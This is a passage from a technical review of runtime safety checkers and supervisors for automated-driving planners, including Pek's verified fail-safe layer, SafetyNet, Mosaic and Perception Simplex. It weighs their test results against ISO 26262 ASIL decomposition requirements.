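5. If this succeeds in time, release the first part of the planner's trajectory and store the manoeuvre. Otherwise, drive the manoeuvre stored in the previous cycle.

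The proof is again by induction. The car starts in a safe state, for example parked. Each cycle then either produces a new verified manoeuvre or leaves the old one available. The old one is still valid because its prediction already included every legal movement.

The same reasoning applies if the planner crashes and sends nothing. It applies even if the checker fails, because a redundant memory holds the last manoeuvre. Pek thinks the memory also removes the need for highly redundant computers in the safety layer. That seems optimistic, because something must still read the memory and operate the steering and brakes. He also later lists redundant hardware among the steps to ASIL D.

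On the country road, this checker does better than NVIDIA's Safety Force Field. If the planner steers into the oncoming lane when a car is 150 m away and both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, they could meet after about 3.4 seconds under the assumptions above. The checker releases the next part of the trajectory only if it has found a way to leave the oncoming car's path within that time. It does not rely on the other driver braking, so it can meet the goal alone in this case, as ISO 26262 requires.

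The check assumes that drivers behind keep a proper distance. In some of Pek's test drives, the car swerved into the neighbouring lane and stopped there, which is safe under that assumption. On a motorway at night, that manoeuvre could violate the separate goal against stopping in a live lane. Pek leaves it to regulators and manufacturers to agree on which states count as safe.

### Foam cars, recorded traffic and a learned planner

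Pek tested the safety layer in a BMW 7 Series on a fenced site in August 2018, making 127 runs over two days at speeds of up to 15 m/s. Foam dummies stood in for stationary cars and pedestrians, while moving cars and pedestrians were simulated in the car's software. Some runs used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and wove from side to side. In one, the planner drove towards a foam car at about 10 m/s without reacting, and the safety layer stopped the BMW directly in front of it. In another, the layer steered the BMW, which was going at 13 m/s, around the obstacle with a sideways acceleration of 4.4 m/s². Pek reports that the car stayed safe in every run.

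For denser traffic he used recordings from the Munich area: a left turn across oncoming vehicles, a lane change into a tight gap, and a pedestrian who steps into the road while looking at a phone. He ran the layer with three planners, one of which ignored all other road users. With this planner, the layer had to brake at up to 6 m/s² at the junction, but the car waited less than two seconds before turning safely.

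The most relevant test for a learned planner was in simulation. An agent trained by reinforcement learning drove ten times for just over eight minutes on a busy three-lane motorway with about 50 other vehicles. It never crashed while the layer restricted it to safe actions, but with the layer off it crashed in nine of the ten drives, once after 30 seconds.

That is good evidence for the checker but awkward for a D(D) + QM(D) split, because this planner clearly did not meet the safety goal itself. Pek considers it an advantage that an agent trained behind the layer does not have to learn to avoid collisions. This training may be quicker, but it leaves the checker alone to meet the safety goal unless the team also trains and tests the planner without the layer.

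The layer works the same way with every planner, so researchers can also put it behind newer ones. *SanDRA* (2025) combines a language model that makes driving decisions with the same three elements: set-based prediction, a fail-safe solution calculated in parallel, and an end state that stays safe indefinitely.

### How often the layer would intervene

A checker that accounts for every legal movement by other road users might brake constantly. To test this, Pek recorded a human driver on four drives along a 17 km commuter route between Munich and Unterschleißheim in March 2019. He later ran the safety layer on the recordings, using the driver's current steering and acceleration, held constant for six seconds, as the planned trajectory. On the 21-minute drive with the most interventions, the layer rejected 101 of 6,157 trajectories (1.64%). Pek examined each rejection and judged 47 justified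 and 54 unnecessary.

| Reason for rejection | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Very uncertain sensor data | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the lane | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | No |
| Optimisation software found no solution | 14 | No |
| Vehicle ahead turning into an unmapped car park | 7 | No |

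Many of these rejections came in clusters. A passenger might not notice an isolated one, because the layer can accept a new trajectory a fifth of a second later. In the longest intervention, however, the car would have slowed from 49 to 32 km/h because of the vehicle entering the car park. This matters for the goal against needless braking. Adding right-of-way rules should remove most of the unnecessary rejections but would make the checker more complex. The 14 software failures are more troubling in a component meant for ASIL D, because Pek could not establish their cause.

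The study doesn't measure how often the layer approves a dangerous trajectory. Pek counts all 6,056 approvals as correct because they were safe by his specification. He also had 31 people use adaptive cruise control in a driving simulator, with and without the layer. They reported feeling significantly safer with it in four of five motorway scenarios. The comparison was biased in the layer's favour, though, because the ordinary cruise control ignored cars cutting in.

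### Where the proof stops

The pedestrian with the phone exposes a weakness in legal safety. Pek's rules forbid pedestrians from crossing in front of a passing car, so the checker would normally assume that this one stays on the pavement. Pek switched the rule off for this pedestrian in advance, and the car braked in time. Pek suggests that a separate predictive module could decide when to do this. But avoiding the pedestrian would then depend on that module, so it would need an ASIL D rating too, and predicting people's intentions is the sort of task that engineers give to a neural network.

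Measurement error is another weak point. Pek converts the standard deviation that the tracking software reports for each measured value into an interval. If the interval extends one standard deviation either side and the errors follow a normal distribution, the true value lies outside it almost a third of the time. A wider interval would be safer but would make the checker reject more trajectories. The checker also places imaginary vehicles at the edge of the sensors' range to protect against traffic too far away to detect, but it has no such protection against a nearby car that the perception software has missed.

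Finally, the car must follow the verified manoeuvre accurately. During the test drives, Pek recorded deviations of up to 2.25 m from the planned position. The BMW had about 67 cm to spare on each side of its lane, so a sideways error of 2.25 m would have put it well into the next lane. Pek proposes building manoeuvres from short segments whose worst-case deviation engineers have calculated beforehand. A student project made 16,000 such segments, but in one of the two published examples the area the car might occupy extended beyond the edge of the road.

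Pek acknowledges that his prototype does not yet meet ASIL D. The proof covers a mathematical model, not the few thousand lines of C++ and Python that run on the car. He wants engineers to write the model in a formal language such as Isabelle or SPARK, use software to check that the program matches it, and then show that the real vehicle behaves like the model. The sensors, computers, steering and brakes that the safety layer relies on would also have to meet ASIL D. His claim that only the safety layer needs certification, not the planner, is therefore true of the planning software but not of the whole car.

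### From a race car to ASIL decomposition

Another TUM group, which works on autonomous racing, made the explicit link to ASIL decomposition. In *Safeguarding complex and learning-based automated driving functions via online verification* (2022) and earlier papers with colleagues, Stahl developed a supervisor for the planner of a driverless race car. Racing teams change their planning software constantly, so certifying each version would be impractical. In Stahl's concept, a formally verified ASIL D monitor intercepts unsafe trajectories, and the team can seek approval for the whole system while the planner stays uncertified.

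The supervisor divides "safe trajectory" into separate requirements and checks each with its own module. The *Trajectory Supervisor Module Documentation* credits students with modules for static safety, RSS and "rule-based reachable sets", which are predictions like Pek's but use the racing rules instead of traffic law. The developers tested the supervisor by injecting faults into scenarios and by running it on data from real drives.

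This arrangement makes the checker easier to review, because an assessor can take one requirement at a time. A race track is much easier to predict than a road, since it has no pedestrians, junctions or oncoming traffic. A carmaker could reuse the structure but would have to replace the rules and show that the new list of requirements is complete. The documentation warns that the software is no substitute for a valid safety concept.

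### A supervisor on its own computer

In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, published with its code in July 2025, Moller, Neher and colleagues applied the race supervisor's idea to the kind of hardware a production car might use. The driving software runs on a powerful computer with an ordinary operating system, while the supervisor runs on a small separate board whose operating system guarantees when each task will run. If the planner's computer freezes or runs out of memory, the supervisor keeps working. This separation provides much of the required freedom from interference.

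For each trajectory, the supervisor checks a few physical limits. Acceleration must stay within a maximum that falls as speed rises, since an engine can't accelerate a fast car as hard as a slow one. The curvature κ of the path must satisfy

|κ| ≤ tan(δ_max) / L

where δ_max is the largest steering angle and L is the distance between the axles. Further limits apply to how quickly the curvature changes and how fast the car rotates. The supervisor also calculates a cost from the distance to a reference path, the deviation from a target speed, and the acceleration. It can use the cost to rank several trajectories, but only the physical limits decide whether a trajectory is valid.

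These limits allow turns that a car could not make at speed. With a steering angle of up to 30° and axles 2.9 m apart, the curvature rule allows a turn with a radius of 5 m, which is fine in a car park. At 20 m/s, the same turn would require a sideways acceleration of about 80 m/s², roughly eight times what ordinary tyres can provide. Sideways acceleration appears only in the cost function, so the published rules contain no firm limit on it.

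### Timing as a safety requirement

The main new idea is a "time safeguard". A perfectly safe trajectory is of little use if it arrives too late, because the car meanwhile continues on a plan based on old information. The supervisor therefore records the time t_recv at which the last valid trajectory arrived, and at every moment t it requires

t − t_recv ≤ T_max

If the wait exceeds T_max, the supervisor assumes a fault and gives a negative verdict. Moller and colleagues cite a benchmark response time of 100 ms for an automated vehicle, compared with 700 to 1,500 ms for a human driver. At 20 m/s, a car travels 2 m in 100 ms and 30 m in 1,500 ms.

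Pek's method already handles late plans, because the car switches to the stored manoeuvre if no new trajectory passes the check in time. Moller and colleagues make the time limit an explicit requirement and monitor it from a separate computer. The timer alone would not catch a faulty planner that keeps resending an old trajectory. The supervisor would also have to compare the trajectory's starting point with the car's actual position, which it already receives.

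They timed 800 checks on the small board and on a much faster desktop system to find out whether the board was fast enough. The board's ARM Cortex-R52 processor runs at 800 MHz, and the desktop's AMD processor at up to 5.1 GHz. Jitter here means the largest deviation from the mean.

| Time per trajectory | ARM board | Desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.100 ms | 0.174 ms |
| Shortest | 1.089 ms | 0.107 ms |
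| Longest | 1.202 ms | 1.529 ms |
| Jitter | 0.102 ms (9.27% of the mean) | 1.355 ms (778.74% of the mean) |

The board is about six times slower on average but far more predictable. Three further runs of 10,000 trajectories each gave similar times, with only a few outliers. The desktop's jitter is as high as 778.74% mainly because its mean is so small. The desktop's slowest check took only a third of a millisecond longer than the board's, and both were far below 100 ms. Predictability and separation from the planner are good reasons to use the board, but these measurements alone would not rule out the desktop.

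For ASIL D, a team would need an upper limit on the running time that holds for every input, and the longest time in a sample does not provide one. The measurements also leave out message delivery between the two computers, which sometimes slowed when the connection was busy.

The times would change once the supervisor checked for other vehicles. Gruber and Althoff point out in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* that the amount of calculation varies greatly with the number of road users nearby. They therefore produce a rough, very cautious answer quickly and refine it for as long as time allows, so that a crowded junction leads to more caution instead of a missed deadline.

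Pek wanted verification to keep up with planners that produce 20 or more trajectories a second, which leaves at most 50 ms for each. On the commuter route, his prediction and fail-safe planning together took about 36 ms on average. If they ran six times slower on the small board, they would take over 200 ms, twice the benchmark. The estimate is crude because the computers and programs differ, but it suggests fitting a full collision check onto such a board will be the hard part.

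### What is missing from the ASIL D argument

The July 2025 prototype has no obstacle check. If the planner steers smoothly into the path of an oncoming lorry, the trajectory satisfies every physical limit and the supervisor approves it. The prototype therefore doesn't meet the first condition for a split, which is to satisfy the safety goal by itself. Moller and colleagues plan to add a simplified check for overlaps between the outlines of the car and other objects at fixed moments in time. Those moments must be close together, or the check could miss a collision that happens between them. Two cars approaching each other at a combined 40 m/s move 10 m closer in a quarter of a second, which is about the sum of their lengths.

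The researchers also plan to include the distance to obstacles in the cost function. That may help the planner choose the better of two safe trajectories, but it can't replace a firm rule.

The prototype also has no working fallback. When Moller and colleagues inserted artificial gaps between the recorded trajectories, the supervisor detected them but only logged warnings. They intend to add a simple planner that can bring the car to a safe stop with limited information. This planner and the logic that switches to it would also need ASIL D. Pek's approach of storing a manoeuvre before anything goes wrong looks easier to defend, since the car does not have to plan one after the failure.

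The TUM supervisor also lacks a link to a hazard analysis, which it needs to show that its list of checks covers every ASIL D goal assigned to it. Conejo, Puig and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles*, started from a hazard analysis when they built a supervisor for an automated Renault Mégane. One of their hazards is control software that fails to follow the speed limit or the planned path. They rate it ASIL B, C or D in three situations and assign each its own safe state, in which the car may stop at once or drive on in a restricted mode. The D case is a one-lane road in heavy traffic and bad weather, with pedestrians trying to cross. Their method turns the fault analysis into a decision tree that runs in the car, so an assessor can trace each reaction back to a hazard. It monitors for faults and does not prove that a trajectory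 avoids other road users, so it would complement a trajectory checker.

Even then, independence would remain a problem. The TUM supervisor is to get its list of nearby objects from the driving software it supervises, so both would miss an oncoming car that was absent from the list, even if they ran on separate processors. The list also includes predictions of where each object will go. Pek's checker instead calculates every legal movement itself. In the newer design, if the driving software wrongly predicts that the oncoming car will turn off, the planner may cross the centre line and the supervisor will rely on the same prediction. To keep the planner at QM(D), a team would have to develop the detection and prediction behind the list to ASIL D or give the supervisor its own view of the road.

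## SafetyNet and Mosaic: measuring a learned planner with rule-based protection

SafetyNet (2021) and Mosaic (April 2026) each measure how a learned planner drives with and without rule-based protection against collisions, which the Munich supervisor does not yet provide. Neither claims an ASIL for any part of its system or derives its checks from a hazard analysis. Their results still give some idea of how many of a learned planner's mistakes a modest set of rules can catch, and how much those rules reduce progress and comfort.

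### Learning to drive by imitation

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) comes from Level 5, a self-driving group that Toyota's subsidiary Woven Planet took over from Lyft in 2021. It uses 380 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco, divided into 25-second scenes, with 300 hours for training the planner and 80 for testing.

The network takes in the tracked positions of nearby road users, a detailed map, the traffic lights and the route, but no camera images. For each moment of the trajectory, it outputs a curvature and a jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A simple model of the car converts these into positions and limits values to what the car can achieve. Training reduces the distance between the network's path and the human driver's.

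Good drivers rarely get into trouble, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of getting out of it. A small error by a network trained to imitate them can therefore carry the car into situations its training data doesn't cover. Vitelli and colleagues shifted the car's position in the training data so that the network also learned to recover. As a side effect, the planner sometimes failed to give way to oncoming traffic near traffic lights.

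The planner imitated human driving more closely when trained on more data. Its average distance from the human's position after four seconds fell from 2.52 m with 5 hours of training data to 1.18 m with 300 hours. But collisions fell only slowly as the data grew, which is the main argument for adding rules.

### The nearest acceptable trajectory

A "fallback layer" tests each trajectory before the car drives it. The tests fall into three groups:

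- **Physical limits:** acceleration, jerk, curvature and the speed of steering changes must stay within bounds that the team found by testing the real vehicle.
- **Traffic law:** the car must not run a red light or stop sign, take another vehicle's right of way or leave the drivable surface.
- **Collisions:** the car must not overlap with the predicted position of another road user, and must keep minimum distances in space and time.

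If the trajectory fails any test, the layer generates alternatives that follow the lane. Some hold a speed, some hold a distance to the vehicle ahead and some stop the car in an emergency. The layer applies the same tests to these and picks the survivor τᵢ that lies closest to the network's trajectory τ_ML:

τ = argmin ‖τ_ML − τᵢ‖

This keeps interventions small. If the network follows a van too closely, the car can drop back a little instead of stopping. But the layer ranks the acceptable trajectories by how closely they resemble the one it just rejected, so it may choose one that barely passes. Vitelli and colleagues don't describe what the car does if every alternative fails.

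The collision test also relies on a prediction module to say where other road users will go, whereas Pek's checker considers every legal movement.

### Twenty times fewer collisions

Vitelli and colleagues measured the effect by replaying the test scenes in a simulator, with the planner driving. Other road users kept to their recorded paths but could change speed to avoid a collision.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With fallback layer | Change |
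|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +30% |

"Collision" here includes coming within 5 cm of a road user, an obstacle or the road edge. "Passive" means the car was more than 5 m/s slower than the human driver had been and had fallen behind the human's position.

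The 95% reduction is large partly because the planner was so poor. It collided about every 11 miles on its own and about every 217 miles with the layer. The second figure is also based on few collisions. If the recorded cars averaged 15 mph, the 80 test hours cover 1,200 miles, and 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles comes to five or six.

Braking became smoother, although a protective layer might be expected to brake more. The network on its own very often braked jerkily, and the layer's limits on jerk prevented much of this. The drawback was that the vehicle made less progress.

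The layer kept collisions low even when the planner had trained on less than 50 hours of driving. Vitelli and colleagues see this as a way to test immature planners safely. But collisions stayed low mostly because of the layer, so these results don't show that the planner could meet a safety goal by itself.

Vitelli and colleagues then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time, which is a lot for a last line of defence. The distance is too short to confirm the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, because a car with that rate has an even chance of covering 150 miles without a collision.

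One of the remaining simulation failures resembles the country-road example and involved weaknesses that might each have been harmless alone. The planner had brought the car close to the dividing line, which the layer allowed because it set no minimum distance to lane boundaries. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the layer could not restore a comfortable gap.

These figures describe planners from 2021. *CaRL* (2025) presented a planner trained by trial and error in simulation. It was the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, in both traffic modes of the public benchmark nuPlan. Mosaic also uses nuPlan and PDM-Closed.

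### Mosaic: two planners and one verifier

Mosaic chooses between a rule-based and a learned planner to control the car. The rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, combines five target speeds with three lines: the lane centre and the lines one metre to either side (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023, *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*). It simulates each of the 15 resulting trajectories over four seconds and picks the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort.

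The learned planner is FlowDrive\*, described in *FlowDrive* (Wang, Taş and colleagues, 2025). Its network turns random noise into a trajectory in a few steps. Wang and colleagues found that a million training scenes might include 350,000 of a stationary car and just one of a certain kind of lane change. They therefore sorted the human trajectories into 20 patterns and trained more often on the rare ones.

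The star marks a version with rules added. This version shifts the network's output sideways to produce 30 candidates, then uses PDM-Closed's scoring rules to choose among them. Mosaic's "rule-based" and "learned" planners are therefore more alike than those labels suggest.

Both planners originally ended with the same emergency check. If the software predicted an at-fault collision within 2.0 s and the car was travelling below 5 m/s, the car braked at 4.05 m/s². Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, switched off both copies and built one shared verifier. They placed it in an "arbitration graph", a decision structure to which Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, had added verification and fallback layers. In each cycle:

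1. Each planner proposes a trajectory.
2. The verifier rejects any trajectory on which it predicts an at-fault collision within 2.0 s.
3. An arbiter scores what is left and picks the higher score, or FlowDrive\* if the scores are equal.
4. If the verifier has rejected both, the car brakes in a straight line at 8.0 m/s².

A rejection therefore no longer leads straight to emergency braking, because the other planner may have a usable plan. Le Large and colleagues also dropped the 5 m/s condition and nearly doubled the braking deceleration, from 4.05 to 8.0 m/s². These two changes belong together, because a car at 20 m/s covers 40 m in two seconds but needs 49 m to stop at the old rate, so it would brake too late for a stationary obstacle. At the new rate it stops in 25 m if the road is dry.

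The arbiter's score is a product of five numbers between 0 and 1:

S = S_coll · S_driv · S_dir · G_prog · S_perf

The first three cover collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. G_prog penalises standing still, and S_perf averages progress, time to collision and comfort. The collision term falls as the overlap between the two vehicles' outlines grows, so a grazing contact lowers the score less than a full impact. A collision that the software predicts more than two seconds ahead therefore lowers a trajectory's score but doesn't rule it out. The designers of any such arbiter, including NVIDIA's arbitration layer, have to decide which predicted collisions rule a trajectory out and which only lower its score.

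### Two seconds on the country road

Suppose FlowDrive\* steers its car into the oncoming lane towards another car, with both travelling at 20 m/s. The verifier rejects the plan when the cars are 80 m apart, and FlowDrive\*'s car begins an emergency stop. If the other driver does not react, FlowDrive\*'s car stops after 2.5 s with the other car 5 m away, and they collide 0.25 s later.

Mosaic would probably avoid this, because driving against the traffic lowers FlowDrive\*'s score and PDM-Closed would propose a path in the correct lane. But then the arbiter and PDM-Closed provide the protection, not the verifier. To claim an ASIL D split, a team would have to develop either the arbiter and PDM-Closed or a stronger verifier to ASIL D.

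The short horizon is also a problem with pedestrians. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), which introduced a harder set of scenes called interPlan, found two cases in which a jaywalker came within PDM-Closed's two-second horizon too late for the planner to avoid them. Mosaic's harder braking may help in such cases, but Mosaic doesn't look further ahead than PDM-Closed.

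### Scores and collisions

The main nuPlan test has 1,118 scenes of 15 seconds each. Other traffic either replays its recorded movements or reacts to the car. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDrive (no added rules) | 91.21 | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| FlowDrive\* | 94.81 | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 92.12 | 41.23 |
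| Mosaic | 95.56 | 94.18 | 54.10 |

Adding rules to FlowDrive raised its score by almost eight points in reactive traffic. Combining the two planners added about one more point there and ten on interPlan, where the scenes are harder and a second planner helps more.

The score alone is a poor measure of safety. A crash with a moving road user reduces a scene's score to zero, while failing the comfort test lowers it by at most 12.5 points, so eight uncomfortable rides can lose as many points as one crash. Mosaic's arbiter also uses a formula that Le Large and colleagues modelled on the benchmark's own, which should improve Mosaic's score more than its driving on a real road.

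At-fault collisions are more informative. In reacting traffic, each original planner caused 25, and Mosaic caused 16. To measure the verifier's effect, Le Large and colleagues removed it and kept both planners and the arbiter. At-fault collisions rose to 40, so the verifier and the emergency stop it triggers prevented 60% of them. Removing the verifier saved less than 3% of the computing time.

The drop from 25 to 16 is harder to interpret because it combines a second planner, a wider check and harder braking. An earlier version of the paper reported lower counts: 20 for each original planner, 14 for Mosaic and 35 without the verifier. It also tested each planner alone with the new verifier, which gave 18 collisions for FlowDrive\* and 17 for PDM-Closed. By those figures, about half the improvement came from the new verifier and half from having a second planner. The revised version attributes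 the safety gain to the verifier and the higher scores to the choice between planners, but differences of three or four collisions are too small to show which account is right.

Some of the remaining collisions may not be driving errors. Dauner and colleagues report that replaying the human driver's route scores 99 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, although the real drivers presumably hit nothing. They also note that objects can appear suddenly in front of the simulated car because the recording car had not seen them until then. Mosaic's 16 collisions are 1.4% of the scenes, not far above the background level suggested by the replay.

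### When both planners fail

The earlier version also counted how often the planners failed in the same time step. The verifier rejected PDM-Closed in 0.30% of time steps and FlowDrive\* in 0.29%. If these failures were independent, the planners would fail together in one or two of the 166,806 steps. They failed together in 141, nearly a hundred times as often.

This is not surprising, because a difficult scene is difficult for both planners, and once one of them has driven the car into a bad position, the other has to plan from there. The planners also share a scoring method and use the same list of road users as the verifier. Mosaic still gains a lot from the second planner, since about three-quarters of rejections left a usable alternative.

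The benchmark probably understates the overlap, because it almost eliminates perception errors. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards learning-based planning* that nuPlan's object positions come from software that processed each recording afterwards and could use later frames to correct earlier ones, which a car on the road cannot do. They also left out night driving and heavy rain, which a car on the road may encounter.

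### The vehicle behind

Mosaic's verifier checks only for at-fault collisions. Under nuPlan's rules, the car is at fault if it hits something stationary, if its front hits a moving road user, or if its side is hit while it is in a junction or across several lanes. It is not at fault if it is struck from behind, and the benchmark's time-to-collision measure also ignores vehicles behind the car.

If the car brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there and a lorry runs into it, the benchmark records some discomfort but no at-fault collision. If the simulated traffic reacts, the lorry would probably stop, because nuPlan's simulated drivers follow a formula that doesn't model distraction. SafetyNet's simulator has a similar limitation, since following vehicles slow down to avoid a crash. Both studies therefore provide little evidence about the goal against braking without cause.

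Mosaic's emergency braking is at least rare. The 141 emergency steps add up to 14 seconds in more than four and a half hours of simulated driving.

This hazard has occurred in real robotaxis. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) examined 7,632 hard-braking events by Cruise robotaxis, some of them justified, and concluded that the cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured people such as pedestrians or cyclists. Cruise recalled its software, which could brake unexpectedly after mispredicting the path of a vehicle close behind. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) linked Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to four collisions, three with injuries. In one case that NHTSA published, the software wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle approaching from behind and braked hard, and the motorcycle ran into the car.

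NHTSA does not attribute the braking in either company's cars to a separate checker. A team would need a test with inattentive drivers following the car to find out how often a checker makes the same mistake.

### Simulated drivers are too polite

nuPlan's reacting vehicles follow the centre of their lane and adjust their speed to whatever is ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists don't react at all. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, point out that these vehicles can't see cars in neighbouring lanes and tend to leave large gaps. They replaced them with a network trained on real traffic and retested 14 planners. Nearly all the scores fell, and PDM-Closed dropped from 93 to 89.

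The size of the effect depends on the replacement traffic model. On a set of hard scenes, PDM-Closed lost only two points in Hagedorn and colleagues' traffic. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used a different learned traffic model, and PDM-Closed's score fell from 75 to 67 on hard scenes, while some learned planners improved. Both studies came before Mosaic and so did not test it. Its lead of one or two points might grow or vanish in more realistic traffic.

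Hagedorn and colleagues also tested lane changes in dense traffic, and the results support keeping a rule-based planner as a backup. CaRL scored 66 among the polite vehicles and 29 among the realistic ones. PDM-Closed dropped less, from 62 to 46, and rule-based planners tended to fail by not changing lanes. That can hold up traffic, but it is usually safer than forcing a lane change.

### Why fewer collisions do not add up to an ASIL

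A low collision count can't replace the careful development that an ASIL requires. Suppose a programming error made Mosaic's verifier ignore vehicles longer than 15 m. The verifier could still prevent most of the collisions in the benchmark, where few vehicles are that long, but it would fail every time an articulated lorry crossed the car's path. The verifier is small enough that a company could probably develop it to ASIL D, but Le Large and colleagues did not set out to do so.

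The percentage of collisions prevented also depends on the planner. SafetyNet's layer prevented 95% of a weak planner's collisions, while Mosaic's verifier prevented 60% of the collisions of two strong planners. This doesn't mean SafetyNet's rules are better, because a weak planner makes many obvious mistakes, such as cutting a corner. As planners improve, simple rules may miss a larger share of their errors. A team that replaces its planner therefore can't assume the old percentage still holds.

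The individual rejections may be more useful to a safety team than the averages. Vitelli and colleagues reviewed SafetyNet's rejections by hand and found that the network tended to treat all vehicles as similar in size, so it planned paths that would have clipped a bus. A safety team needs to identify specific weaknesses like this for a SOTIF analysis, and can test for this one again after each round of training.

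## Safety layers with their own view of the road: Simplex designs and Certified Control

Mosaic's verifier and the supervisor planned in Munich both get their list of road users from the same software as the planner, so they miss whatever the planner misses. A group centred on the University of Illinois tried to solve this by giving the protective part its own simple obstacle detector, and later let it use some information from the learned part. Researchers at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute instead require the planner to provide sensor measurements showing that its path is clear, which a very small program checks.

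### The Simplex architecture

Both lines of work start from Simplex, a control-system design that Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. A Simplex system runs two controllers side by side: a high-performing one that is too complex to verify, which can be a neural network, and a simple, cautious one that has been verified. Switching logic leaves the complex controller in charge as long as the simple one could still take over and keep the system safe.

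*Certified Control* (Chow, Richmond and colleagues) describes how engineers decide when the system should switch to the simple controller. They define the safe states, such as those without a collision, and then a smaller "recovery region" from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The system switches at the edge of that region. For a car approaching a wall, the edge is the last point from which the simple controller can still brake in time, as in NVIDIA's Safety Force Field. The Boeing 777 similarly backs up its sophisticated controller with one based on the control laws of the older 747.

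In ISO 26262 terms, the complex controller would be QM(D) and the simple one D(D), and the switching logic would keep the full ASIL D.

Chow and colleagues point out that Simplex assumes the controller is the hardest part to get right, but in a self-driving car, perception is harder. Simplex adds a second, simpler controller, but both rely on the same software to turn sensor data into a list of obstacles. If that software misses an obstacle, the switching logic won't hand control to the simple controller, which wouldn't brake for the obstacle anyway.

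One remedy is to duplicate perception too. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a main path that combines the outputs of several different AI models by voting, and a separate deterministic fallback path. One monitor excludes models that disagree with the others, and another checks the fallback path. The Illinois group's approach is narrower but easier to analyse.

### A detector simple enough to analyse

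*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) begins with four fatal crashes of cars under automated control that have public investigation reports. In three, the system didn't detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. The paper therefore concentrates on failures to detect that an obstacle exists.

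Their design, which an early version of the paper called Synergistic Redundancy, has two layers. The "mission layer" performs the whole driving task, including avoiding collisions. In the experiments it was Apollo 5.0, Baidu's open-source driving software. The "safety layer" looks for obstacles with lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, and compares them with the mission layer's list. If the list is missing an obstacle that the car could hit before stopping, the safety layer brakes.

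The safety layer has to do much less than ordinary perception. It needs the distance to an obstacle and a line on the road that the car must not cross, but it doesn't need to identify the obstacle. It can also ignore anything completely hidden behind a nearer obstacle. Underestimating a distance only makes the car more cautious, but the team must set a firm limit on how much the layer can overestimate it.

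The detector is an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering. A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, so each direction gives a column of points, starting on the road near the car. The algorithm calculates the slope between each point and the next. On a flat road the slope stays near zero. If it changes by more than 10°, the algorithm treats the point as part of an obstacle.

This provably works when two neighbouring beams hit a vertical surface, such as the back of a van. The slope between those two points is 90°, and it reached 90° from 0° in only two changes, so at least one change was 45° or more, well above the threshold. If only one beam hits the obstacle, detection depends on how steeply that point rises from the last point on the road.

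*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), an earlier paper on the same algorithm, turned this geometry into a straight line that is always on the safe side. For the simulated car in *Perception Simplex*, the algorithm is sure to pick out an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034 (both in metres)

The back of a saloon car is about 0.75 m high, so the guarantee begins at 21.2 m. Bansal and colleagues convert this into a maximum safe speed. If D is the available stopping distance, a the braking rate and L the delay before braking,

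v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

With a margin of 0.1 m, braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 s, the limit is 17.7 m/s. Other values change it considerably:

| Change | Guaranteed detection range | Safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 m | 64 km/h |
| Obstacle only 0.3 m high | 9.0 m | 41 km/h |
| Braking at 4 m/s² | 21.2 m | 47 km/h |
| Delay of 48 ms | 21.2 m | 63 km/h |
| Haze, which cuts lidar range to a tenth | 10 m | 44 km/h |
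| Lidar on Waymo's cars, obstacle at least 0.5 m high | 75 m | 120 km/h |

The 48 ms is the sum of the longest running times that Bansal and colleagues measured for the safety layer's two programs, so the 10 ms in their calculation looks too low. The gap makes little difference, and the choice of lidar matters far more.

### What the guarantee requires

The proof assumes that every beam returns from the first solid thing it meets. Smoke, rain and very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces can break this assumption. By the paper's rule of thumb, dense fog cuts the range by a factor of 100, to 1 m for the simulated lidar. The algorithm needs at least one point on the road in front of the obstacle, but the lowest beam reaches the road only at 3.9 m, so there is no guarantee in dense fog at any speed. Obstacles must also be wide enough for a beam to hit them, about 17 cm at 75 m for Waymo's lidar.

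The software has a more awkward gap. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from road. The algorithm then groups the points and filters out noise, and nobody has proved that these later steps never discard a real obstacle.

Bansal and colleagues checked the whole detector on recordings from 16 clear-weather scenes in Waymo's public dataset. Of 98,224 labelled objects, 7,565 were far enough away for the method and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison showed that the detector had found 7,402 of these. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had split into two boxes. They concluded that the detector had missed none. The result is encouraging, but the same vehicle counts again in every frame, so there were far fewer than 7,565 separate obstacles. The test also didn't count false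 alarms.

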